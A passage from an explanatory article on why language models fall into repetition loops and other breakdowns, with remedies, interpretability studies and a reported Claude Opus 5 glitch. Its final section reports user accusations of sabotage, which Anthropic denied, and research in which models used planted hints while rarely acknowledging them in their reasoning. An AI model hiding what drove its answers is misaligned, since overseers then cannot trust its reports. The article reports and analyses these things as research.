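False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use than in this test, where half the responses looped. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 responses loop. With the rates for R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, the detector would catch about 7 of them and also flag 238 of the 990 normal responses, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. Stopping the model at every alarm would do more harm than good. Using the alarm to start a closer check, such as a stricter count of repeated text, would be safer. The detector also needs access to hidden states, which users of closed models don't have. Duan and colleagues tested it only on their own set of loop-prone problems.

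### Why a higher temperature leaves answers too long

The most common remedy for loops is raising the temperature. In Pipis and colleagues' tests, loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 student models still wrote substantially longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B. The researchers call temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct what the student models failed to learn.

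The earlier example of a hard step shows why. The teacher gives the right step a probability of 70%, while the student gives it 14%, the same as each of four wrong steps. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the teacher needs 1.4 tries on average and the student needs 7. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of these five steps and the circular one more even, but it can't raise the right step above one in six, so the student would still need at least six tries on average.

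Duan and colleagues note that higher temperatures also often make reasoning less accurate. They found that numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

Penalties act directly on the logits of tokens that have already appeared. There are three common kinds:

- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has appeared at least once.
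- A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared.
- A repetition penalty divides a positive logit by a fixed number, or multiplies a negative one by it.

Suppose a model is choosing between "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", with logits of 4, 3 and 2. "Wait" has already appeared ten times and the other two never have.

| Setting | New logit of "Wait" | "Wait" | "So" | "Therefore" |
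|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Presence penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 30.7% | 50.7% | 18.6% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.3 | 1 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 3.33 | 50.5% | 36.2% | 13.3% |

The presence penalty is enough to change the greedy choice here, but it does little once a loop is established. If "Wait" has a probability of 99.9%, a presence penalty of 1.5 lowers it only to about 99.6%, even if none of the alternatives has appeared yet. A frequency penalty grows with each use, so a penalty of 0.3 would overcome the same lead after 24 uses. But frequency penalties are a poor fit for long reasoning because they also penalize words that any text needs. After 100 uses, the logit of "the" would fall by 30, making the word almost impossible to generate.

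Late in a long response, nearly every common word has already appeared, so a presence penalty lowers all their scores by the same amount. Their order stays the same, but unused tokens, including some words in other languages, become more likely relative to them. This may be why Qwen warns that high presence penalties can occasionally cause "language mixing" and a slight loss of performance.

### What developers recommend

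Qwen's model card recommends a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce endless repetition, and gives different settings for different uses. The newer card for Qwen3.6-27B, reproduced in *Qwen3.6 Highlights* by the hosting company FriendliAI, sets the penalty to 0 for general thinking. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

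| Model and use | Temperature | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking, general tasks | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking, precise coding | 0.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, not thinking, general tasks | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, not thinking, reasoning tasks | 1.0 | 1.5 or 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking, general tasks | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3, all tasks | 1.0 | Not specified |

The fourth row has two values because the Qwen3.5 card gives conflicting ones. The zero for coding makes sense because a program has to reuse its variable names exactly. The zero for Qwen3.6 could mean that the newer model loops less, but that model is also three times as large as the 9B model, which might explain the difference.

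A developer disagreed with Google's advice in *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, complaining that at a temperature of 1 the model made many unrequested changes to code, such as removing logs. The developer and Google may both be right, since a setting that helps a model leave a loop also makes its other choices less predictable.

Users of newer Gemini models can no longer make this choice. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k (a setting that keeps only the *k* most probable tokens) on 21 July 2026. Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* reports that those two models accept all three settings but ignore them, and that later generations will reject any request that includes them. A developer who raises the temperature on Gemini 3.6 Flash to stop a loop may therefore see the loop stop by chance and wrongly conclude that the change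 worked.

### Blocking, budgets and rewinding

Software can also forbid repetition outright with an *n*-gram block, which sets a token's probability to zero if it would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text. With *n* = 3 and each word as one token, a model that has written "I love oranges. I love" can't write "oranges" again. The block guarantees that no three-token sequence occurs twice, but it also prevents the model from quoting an earlier sentence or repeating a long name. A block on 30-token sequences would leave most prose unaffected but would still break the tables in Qwen's model card. An *n*-gram block of any length also fails to stop a loop in which the model keeps paraphrasing the same content.

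A token budget limits the length of a loop but doesn't prevent it. Qwen suggests a maximum output of 32,768 tokens for most queries and 81,920 for contest-level mathematics and programming. If a model with the larger budget starts repeating a 12-token sentence at token 5,000, it can write another 76,920 tokens before reaching the limit, while the counting rule would end the loop after 258 tokens. A smaller budget stops loops sooner but cuts off hard problems that need the space. A survey by Zhang and colleagues describes methods that set the budget according to the difficulty of the question, and others that raise the probability of the end marker. Ending the response this way saves tokens but may leave the user without an answer.

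Software can rewind a looping response by deleting the loop, going back to an earlier point and letting the model continue from there, but something else has to change as well. When Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding to restart a response from just before its final loop, the student model fell back into the loop. Switching to its stronger teacher avoided this, and a higher temperature might also have helped.

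The rewind must also go back far enough, since even the teacher got stuck when it had to continue a long, confused attempt. Ideas start to repeat before the wording does, so cutting only the exact copies may leave in place the repeated ideas that led to them. If Duan and colleagues' warning times hold elsewhere, rewinding to at least 2,000 tokens before the first exact repeat would be a reasonable first try.

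### Training against repetition

All of these remedies leave the model as likely to loop next time. Unlikelihood training, a method from 2019, changes the model by adding a term to the usual training loss:

loss = −ln *p*(correct token) − *α* · Σ ln(1 − *p*(*c*))

The sum covers the tokens *c* that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one, so the model can still repeat a word where the training text does. The factor *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* = 1, a wrong repeated token adds 2.30 to the loss if its probability is 90%, and 0.11 if its probability is 10%. Zhang and colleagues cite later work arguing that such penalties may not fully correct the model's skewed probabilities.

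Another method, HAPAX, leaves tokens out of the training loss if an induction head could predict them by copying, so the model gets no direct reward for copying. This could also weaken useful copying, such as repeating a name correctly.

Better distillation data would address the learning errors behind many reasoning loops. In Pipis and colleagues' model of a hard step, greedy decoding picks the circular step only if the teacher takes it with a probability above 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of useful steps the student can't tell apart. With five such steps, the threshold is one in six, so removing enough circular passages to lower the teacher's rate from 30% to 15% would end the loop. But the student would then pick one of the five steps and be right only a fifth of the time, unless it could also learn from the data which step to choose. Removing too many passages could also leave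 the student less able to go back after a real mistake.

Rewards that penalize repetition have some of the best published results, and helped to nearly eliminate loops in Liquid AI's small reasoning model. But they depend on a detector, and if it counts only exact copies, the model can avoid the penalty by rewording its loop. When the loop rate falls, developers should therefore also check that responses got shorter or more accurate.

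### Turning down the copying components

A developer with access to the weights can instead weaken the induction heads or repetition neurons that help sustain loops. When Doan and colleagues switched off induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the model looped less, but it also became worse at recognising patterns in its prompt and some of its output was broken. The damage was more gradual in Qwen2.5 7B.

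Repetition neurons in the middle layers are a better target than those in the late layers. The researchers compared the two groups on translation and on judging whether film reviews were positive, after giving the model five examples of each task.

| Neurons switched off | Czech to English (BLEU) | German to English (BLEU) | Chinese to English (BLEU) | Film reviews (F1 score, originally 0.889) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
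| 250 in the middle layers | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.896 |
| 250 in the late layers | −4.0 | −3.6 | −8.2 | 0.857 |

Doan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that scaling the components down might do less damage than switching them off. In the earlier invented example of "I love oranges", halving the induction head's effect would lower the probability of "oranges" after ten copies from 75% to 28%, making the loop much easier to leave. It would also lower the probability after a single copy from 23% to 11%, when copying is often useful, for instance when a biography repeats its subject's surname. A developer could reduce this harm by turning the components down only after a detector finds a loop.

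### Agents that repeat tool calls

An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to run commands or click on web pages, and reads the results before its next step. It can also loop by repeating the same failing tool call. In the forum thread *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a poster who appears to be Google staff calls this a "tool execution loop" and says it can occur when Gemini 3 meets an unexpected error and tries too hard to fix it. The poster advises stopping the agent immediately and telling it to attempt the fix only once, then report the error. Another user wrote that a similar instruction had helped, along with splitting the work into single steps.

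This explanation doesn't fit every report in the thread. One user had asked the agent to investigate three bugs and told it not to fix anything. Another had used Antigravity eight hours a day without trouble until loops suddenly began, and the loops continued in a new chat and across several Gemini models. The sudden start suggests a change on Google's side.

The reports also conflict about which models loop. Some posters in this thread said that Claude models in Antigravity did not have the problem, while a poster in the browser-agent thread said that all models, including Claude, had it for a few hours. If the second report is right, those loops probably came from software or instructions that the models shared. The two threads may describe different faults.

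Software can detect a tool loop by comparing each call, its inputs and its result with earlier ones, but identical calls are not always a fault. The browser agent had to wait four minutes before checking a page, and its tool could wait only 60 seconds at a time, so the correct plan included four identical calls. A limit on repeated errors would be safer than a limit on repeated calls. Neither limit would have caught this agent's loop, which occurred in its reasoning before the next call, so developers need to monitor both the calls and the text between them.

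### Loops under forced output formats

Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data as labelled fields. To guarantee the format, the software can set to zero the probability of every token that would break it and scale up the rest. This can remove the token the model would otherwise have generated.

Suppose the model has finished its answer but is still inside a JSON text field. It assigns a probability of 90% to the end marker, 6% to the word "end" and 4% to the closing quotation mark. The software blocks the end marker because the field is still open. That leaves "end" with 60% and the quotation mark with 40%, so greedy decoding writes "end". If the same thing happens at the next step, the repetition also starts to make further repetition more likely.

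This example is invented, but a developer in the Gemini 3 thread reported similar output from Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote "end.end.end" until it ran out of tokens. The developer blamed the forced format and stopped the loops by describing the fields in the prompt instead, with guidance for the reasoning. When the format is critical, the developer suggested letting the model reason freely first, then formatting the result with a simple program or a cheap model. The developer also had a rule never to add nested fields with fixed lists of allowed values to an already large format.

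The explanation is plausible, but the developer changed both the format and the instructions for reasoning, so either change could have stopped the loops. Running the same prompt with and without the forced format would show whether the format made the difference.

### Why arguing can prolong a loop

Users often respond to a loop by telling the model to stop. In *Repeated-response failure in Cursor assistant conversation*, a user of OpenAI's Codex model asked for a different response up to ten times and kept getting much the same answer. Cursor advised starting a new chat and asking the original question again, without mentioning the repetition.

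The copying mechanism supports this advice, because the old answers stay in the context, where the model can copy them. The complaints also create a pattern. After five complaints, each followed by the same answer, that answer is the most predictable response to a sixth. A request such as "stop repeating the summary" also adds another instance of the word "summary" to the context. A fresh context removes both the old answers and the pattern.

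The user objected that the chat was new, with fewer than 20 entries, and that much longer chats had worked well. Cursor had counted 33 messages, though both figures could be right if the user counted only one side of the conversation. Cursor then agreed that a loop in such a short chat was not normal. Length alone therefore doesn't explain this case, and something else may have caused the first repeated answer.

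The user also pointed out that a project needs its context, which starting over discards. Going back to the last good message keeps more of it, but one poster in the Gemini 3 thread found that this only worked sometimes and otherwise had to abandon the whole session. Users can then copy the files, decisions and error messages that the task needs into a new chat and leave out the repeated answers.

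Qwen recommends that the conversation history include a reasoning model's final answers but not its thinking. Qwen's chat template removes the thinking automatically, but developers who use other software have to do it themselves. Otherwise, a loop in the model's reasoning on one turn can become part of its input on the next.

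## Judging what a breakdown shows about internal processing

Strange output alone is the weakest evidence of what happened inside the model. It shows that the model can fail in this way but rarely shows why, because different faults can produce the same text.

Reading out the hidden states gives stronger evidence. It can show that a layer contains a piece of information, though the model may never use it. An intervention gives stronger evidence still. If changing one component changes the failure, that component affects the failure, although others may contribute. Researchers also need a control, such as activating random neurons, as Hiraoka and Inui did, because almost any disturbance can alter a reply.

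Users of closed models can change only the wording or instructions in the input. These changes can narrow down the cause of a breakdown but can't locate it inside the model.

### Counting ten apples

Venkatesh's May 2026 study applies all three kinds of evidence to one small failure. Venkatesh gave five instruction-tuned models a list in which "apple" appeared ten times and asked for the count as a single number. A second list had "banana" in place of one "apple", and a third had ten different words. Every word was one token, so the tokenizer can't explain the errors. The models used greedy decoding, and each gave the same answer in all ten runs of each prompt.

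| Model | Ten apples | Ten apples, with commas | Nine apples and a banana | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

To find out whether the failing models had the right number internally, Venkatesh trained a linear probe at each layer. The probe estimates the count from the hidden state *h* at the end of the prompt:

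estimated count = *w* · *h* + *b*

The formula's *w* and *b* were fitted to lists of 3 to 15 apples, always leaving out one list for testing. The score, R², is 1 for perfect estimates and about 0 for always guessing the average. In Llama 3.2 1B, it was above 0.99 from the first layer on. Counts from 3 to 15 have a variance of 14, so an R² of 0.99 means an average squared error of 0.14, or a typical error of about 0.4 apples. So although the model answered "8", a simple formula could recover "10" from its hidden states.

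However, the probe may be reading the prompt's length rather than a count of apples. The rest of the prompt never changed, so its length was always the number of apples plus a constant. A hidden state that recorded only the length would give the same score, and the near-perfect score after a single layer makes that explanation quite plausible.

Venkatesh then used the logit lens to see where the wrong answer took over. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading number changed from 12 to 8 in the feed-forward block of layer 14 of 16. In the 3B model, the leading number became 14 at layer 22, 10 at layer 24 and 14 again at layer 26 of 28. Venkatesh concludes that a late feed-forward block overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

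The interventions support this better in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one. Setting the layer-14 block to zero in the 1B model left its answer for ten apples at 8. The answer for twelve or fifteen apples went from 8 to 16, and the correct answer for eight apples became 7. The block clearly affects the answer, but removing it never produced a correct one. The logit lens gave 12 just before this block for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so the block seems to replace one wrong number with another.

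In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the layer-26 block's output with its average output on the lists of different words. The model then answered 11 instead of 14 for ten apples, which is still wrong, and correctly answered 11 for eleven apples. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces restored the right answer for ten. With these separators, the block favoured the correct number over the wrong one, the reverse of its effect with spaces.

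This is good evidence that a model can represent a fact it fails to state. The 3B model can produce the right number when the punctuation changes, and even when its final answer is wrong, the right number is briefly the top candidate inside the network. Seeing it there requires a read-out of the network's internal state, whereas in answer thrashing the correct answer appears in the written working. Most of the study's internal tests used only one prompt per condition, so how often this happens is still unknown.

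### Why attention sinks don't explain the miscount

Venkatesh found that attention did not collapse onto a few of the apples, after checking for this because a list of identical words looks like the input that makes models lose track of a request to repeat a word. The opening marker received the most attention at every layer in all three tasks, including those the models got right. Attention among the listed words was about as spread out in the models that failed as in those that succeeded.

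Venkatesh also found little difference between the ten apples and the list containing a banana, but this comparison is less useful because the failing models got both lists wrong. The study didn't measure whether the apples' hidden states became abnormally large, and it didn't switch off any sink neurons. However, Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of copies to create a sink, so ten apples after an instruction are very unlikely to create one.

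The two failures also arise in different layers. The sink neurons act in the first few, while the wrong count becomes dominant near the last. Correcting the sink neurons would probably not fix the counting error, and adding commas is not known to fix the sink-neuron failure. The similarity of the inputs is a reason to test for a shared cause, but it doesn't show that there is one.

Qwen2.5 3B also left information unused. In 10 of its 36 layers, the banana received two to four times as much attention as an apple, yet the model answered 10. This is only a measurement of attention, so it doesn't show which step failed to turn that attention into a corrected count.

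### When Claude Opus 5 continued the user's message

Outsiders have much less evidence to examine when a closed model such as Claude Opus 5 breaks down. Reports began in late July 2026 that it was continuing users' messages instead of answering them. The fragments that triggered this looked ordinary but implied that more text was coming, and the model wrote stories, proofs and messages from invented users.

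*I sent Claude Opus 5* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, measured a related effect with formatting marks normally used as dividers or headings. The tests included 649 requests through Amazon Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's API. Ten identical requests produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens.

One explanation is that the model failed to separate the user's message from its own reply. A chat template puts markers around each message. Without them, according to a post in *Edward James Young's Shortform*, the model would receive undivided text and might continue the user's message. The blogger sent an unfinished document header to test whether pieces of the template were leaking into the replies. Some replies began with characters that extended the user's last word into a longer one, so the model was continuing the user's text.

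That rules out the template as the source of the words. A missing end marker could have the same effect, but another test makes this unlikely. When the blogger cut off an ordinary sentence mid-word, the model responded all 12 times that the message was incomplete. This means it could detect where the user's turn ended, at least when the text didn't look like a document.

The instructions before the message also made a large difference.

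| Instructions | Thinking | Replies that continued a document |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off or on | 7–10 of 12 |
| A one-line description of a helpful assistant | Off | 9 of 12 |
| The same line | On | 1 of 12 |
| A statement that the model is chatting with a user | Off or on | 0 of 24 |

These results fit confusion over roles well, because telling the model that there was a user and a conversation fixed the problem. That remedy may not work for every fragment, though, since users in the thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* saw similar behaviour in Claude's own app and through another service with its default instructions.

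A second explanation is that Opus 5 was behaving like a base model. This describes the continuations well, but its chat training still affected the output. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) points out that even the invented users wrote in Claude's style, with words Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing". The two explanations are compatible, because a model that treats a message as an unfinished document would be likely to continue it.

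The third explanation is that the replies contained traces of training data. Several users received conversations about mental illness, flattery or attempts to bypass safety rules, which could resemble examples from safety training. The original poster suspected that people were more likely to share such replies than recipes. The user who saw almost only these conversations had also mostly used a fragment that mentioned a transcript, which may have steered the model towards conversations.

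The blog's results are evidence against the model reciting memorised documents. Several replies shared a title about a cartographer's confession, but no two had the same text. A memorised document would be more likely to recur word for word. Training shaped the replies, as it shapes all output, but nobody has matched them to particular training examples.

Many attempts to reproduce the behaviour failed. One user tried more than 30 times in Claude's app without success, then managed it through the developer interface. Another succeeded about 70% of the time after changing one punctuation mark. A third compared accounts on the same plan and concluded that some couldn't show the effect. After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5. Anthropic may have changed something, but Nicholls found no public comment from the company. The conditions differed, so the failures don't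 refute the successes, but they leave the overall rate unknown.

### Testing for confusion over roles

Researchers can test this kind of confusion directly in open models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text in the model's own message, a user's message or a system message, so that only the role markers differed. In 13 of 25 models, the hidden states distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify which message was their own, while none of the other 12 could.

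The researchers then edited the difference in six of the seven models, testing one of them both with and without thinking. When they gave the model's own message the values of a user's message, the rate at which the model claimed the message as its own fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made models claim messages from users, though the size of this effect varied widely. Editing random directions had much less effect, and the models still answered at least 93% of unrelated questions correctly.

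The Opus 5 case lacks this evidence. The role explanation would be much better supported if Anthropic found that the fragment weakened such a mark and that restoring the mark stopped the continuations.

### Asking the model what happened

When asked, Opus 5 consistently attributed its invented text to the user, but the conversation log shows that the user hadn't written it. In two of the blog's runs, the model made the same mistake without being asked. It invented a user message, began reasoning about it as if someone had sent it, and in one case gave the imaginary user advice on making mooncakes.

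Other models also misattribute their own words. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked about the source immediately, the models always identified their own words correctly. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's, an average of 57%, which is barely better than guessing. Without feedback, the models were strongly biased towards attributing words to the user.

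A true statement isn't necessarily introspective either. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report.
- That dependence must be internal, and not come from the model reading its own output.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just put the state into words.

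In one of the blog's runs, Opus 5 drafted a suitable reply and then failed to stop, writing "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times. Eventually it wrote, "I've clearly gotten stuck in a loop". This statement was accurate, but it fails the third condition because anyone reading the text could have reached the same conclusion.

Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as "dust", to the hidden states and asking the model whether it notices anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the concept before writing the word, and named it correctly, about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an added concept, it never reported one.

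A "yes" in this experiment is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose half the trials contain an added concept, and the model says "no" in 80% of those and in all the others. After a "no", the chance that a concept was present is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%. The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked the broader question of whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 20% of trials with no added concept.

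Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a false explanation can arise. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the hidden states before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have this effect, so the model was using some record of its earlier state.

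*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also altered hidden states without changing the visible text, and identified internal components that affect whether and where the model reports a change. Reports can thus depend on internal states without describing them correctly. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), a Qwen model reported an inserted memory from another participant in 96.1% of cases where there was one, and in 1.1% of cases where nothing had been inserted. But it could hardly distinguish another model's memory from a copy of its own.

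Researchers disagree about what should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature setting as a minimal case, but reject its account of how it wrote a creative text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which the model must judge its temperature better than a different model that sees the same prompt and output. This standard is also sensible for explanations of breakdowns, because a model's account adds nothing about its internal processing if another model can give an equally good explanation from the transcript.

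The results are mixed, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A model's explanation can still be a useful hypothesis. Opus 5 correctly predicted that it would use words for absence more often when completing titles about people who record things, such as cartographers, than titles about people who make things. It attributed this to literary genre, but that explanation failed when the blogger put the title in a survey log and the same endings appeared.

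### Conclusions people reach too quickly

A single reply is poor evidence that a looping model is in distress, because replies from the same model contradict each other. The "Done." loop contained no complaint, while other replies from the same model described terror. Nicholls generated several hundred replies and found that, after similar openings, Opus 5 declared itself conscious in one and called itself an empty room in another. In one reply, the model replaced part of its apparent collapse with a bracketed note stating that about 2,000 characters of repeated tokens followed, so it was describing a breakdown rather than having one. These contradictions can't rule out a distress-like state in a particular run, but measurements like those Soligo and colleagues made in Gemma's middle layers would be better evidence.

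**Strange output alone doesn't show that a model is leaking hidden data.** One of the first replies Nicholls received from Claude was an accurate biography of Nicholls's late father. It seemed uncanny, but the father was a public figure, and Nicholls had already told Claude his name and profession. Some users thought they were seeing other people's prompts or internal Anthropic messages. A model trained on many prompts can invent convincing ones, so confirming a leak requires an independent copy of the data to compare with the output. Even the weaker claim that GPT-5 had been trained on certain phrases relied on repeated translations and a control model.

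**A model's fluent explanation of its behaviour may not be true.** In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and one complained that it admitted its mistakes when challenged. Anthropic denied any deliberate sabotage. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports the objection of software entrepreneur Drew Breunig that questioning the model proves nothing, because after a failed session it almost always apologises, even for a correct decision. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is also an incomplete record. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints to choose their answers but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.
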